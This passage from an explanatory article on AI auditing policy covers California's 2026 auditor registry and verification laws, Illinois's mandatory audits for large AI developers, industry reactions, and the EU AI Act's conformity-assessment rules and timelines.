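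Defenders of auditing, including the German Marshall Fund itself, reply that these are faults of badly designed audits. Before an audit starts, the parties should settle who audits, what they examine, why, and by which standard. Readers can then compare results and see what an audit left out. This answers the Google case well, because a stricter standard would probably have changed the result.

Standards make an audit more informative, but somebody also has to require the audit, read it and act on a bad result. New York's hiring law prescribes a calculation and requires independent auditors, yet few employers have published an audit. A company can also use an accurate but narrow audit to reassure customers.

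### California's auditor registry

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A journalist who sends a chatbot paired questions would therefore probably not need to register.

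According to the official summary on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not conduct an audit if they have a financial or other interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They must give the audited company a signed report and may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. The public can report misconduct by auditors, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. Accountants and accounting firms licensed in California can be exempt from some of these rules because their own board already oversees them.

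Legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. An early version would have barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they are working on the audit. An auditor can therefore give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends, unless the general rule on conflicts of interest prevents it.

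The other law, SB 813, gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). The framework is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the senator who wrote the bill. Neither law requires a company to undergo an audit, but Goyal and colleagues cite a California law on companion chatbots, approved a day later, as one that requires audits or related assessments.

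Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires the largest developers of advanced AI to hire independent auditors every year. The version its legislature passed applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It gives auditors all the materials they reasonably need and requires developers to publish a summary of the findings, according to the California committee's analysis.

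The industry is divided over these laws. OpenAI supported both California laws and called for mandatory national requirements, and it and Anthropic had both backed the Illinois law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. TechNet, another trade group, made a similar argument against an earlier version of SB 813, pointing to different proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. A company that sells the same model in every state has reason to worry that states may define a good audit differently. But audits under the final law are voluntary, so the law adds little burden until another law requires such an audit.

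The July version of California's SB 813 would have had a small commission set the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to do this for medicine, finance, transport and everything else. Legislators later dropped the commission and told the agency to consult working groups instead, which answers much of the objection. The final version passed the Assembly 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

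Supporters of the registry bill also have interests at stake. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, backed it early on (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). A registry can keep out incompetent auditors, but it can also protect established firms from competition, especially if the fees, which the agency has yet to set, are high.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

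The EU's AI Act requires a compliance check before a high-risk system goes on the market. Under Article 43, providers do this check themselves for most of the high-risk systems that the act lists by use, including hiring software. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, are involved mainly in some biometric systems and in products such as medical devices that already need outside approval.

As adopted in 2024, the act applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and welfare, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies can find the date that binds them in the amended text of the act. Under either timetable, a job applicant in the EU can't assume that anyone outside the vendor has tested the software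 that ranks her.
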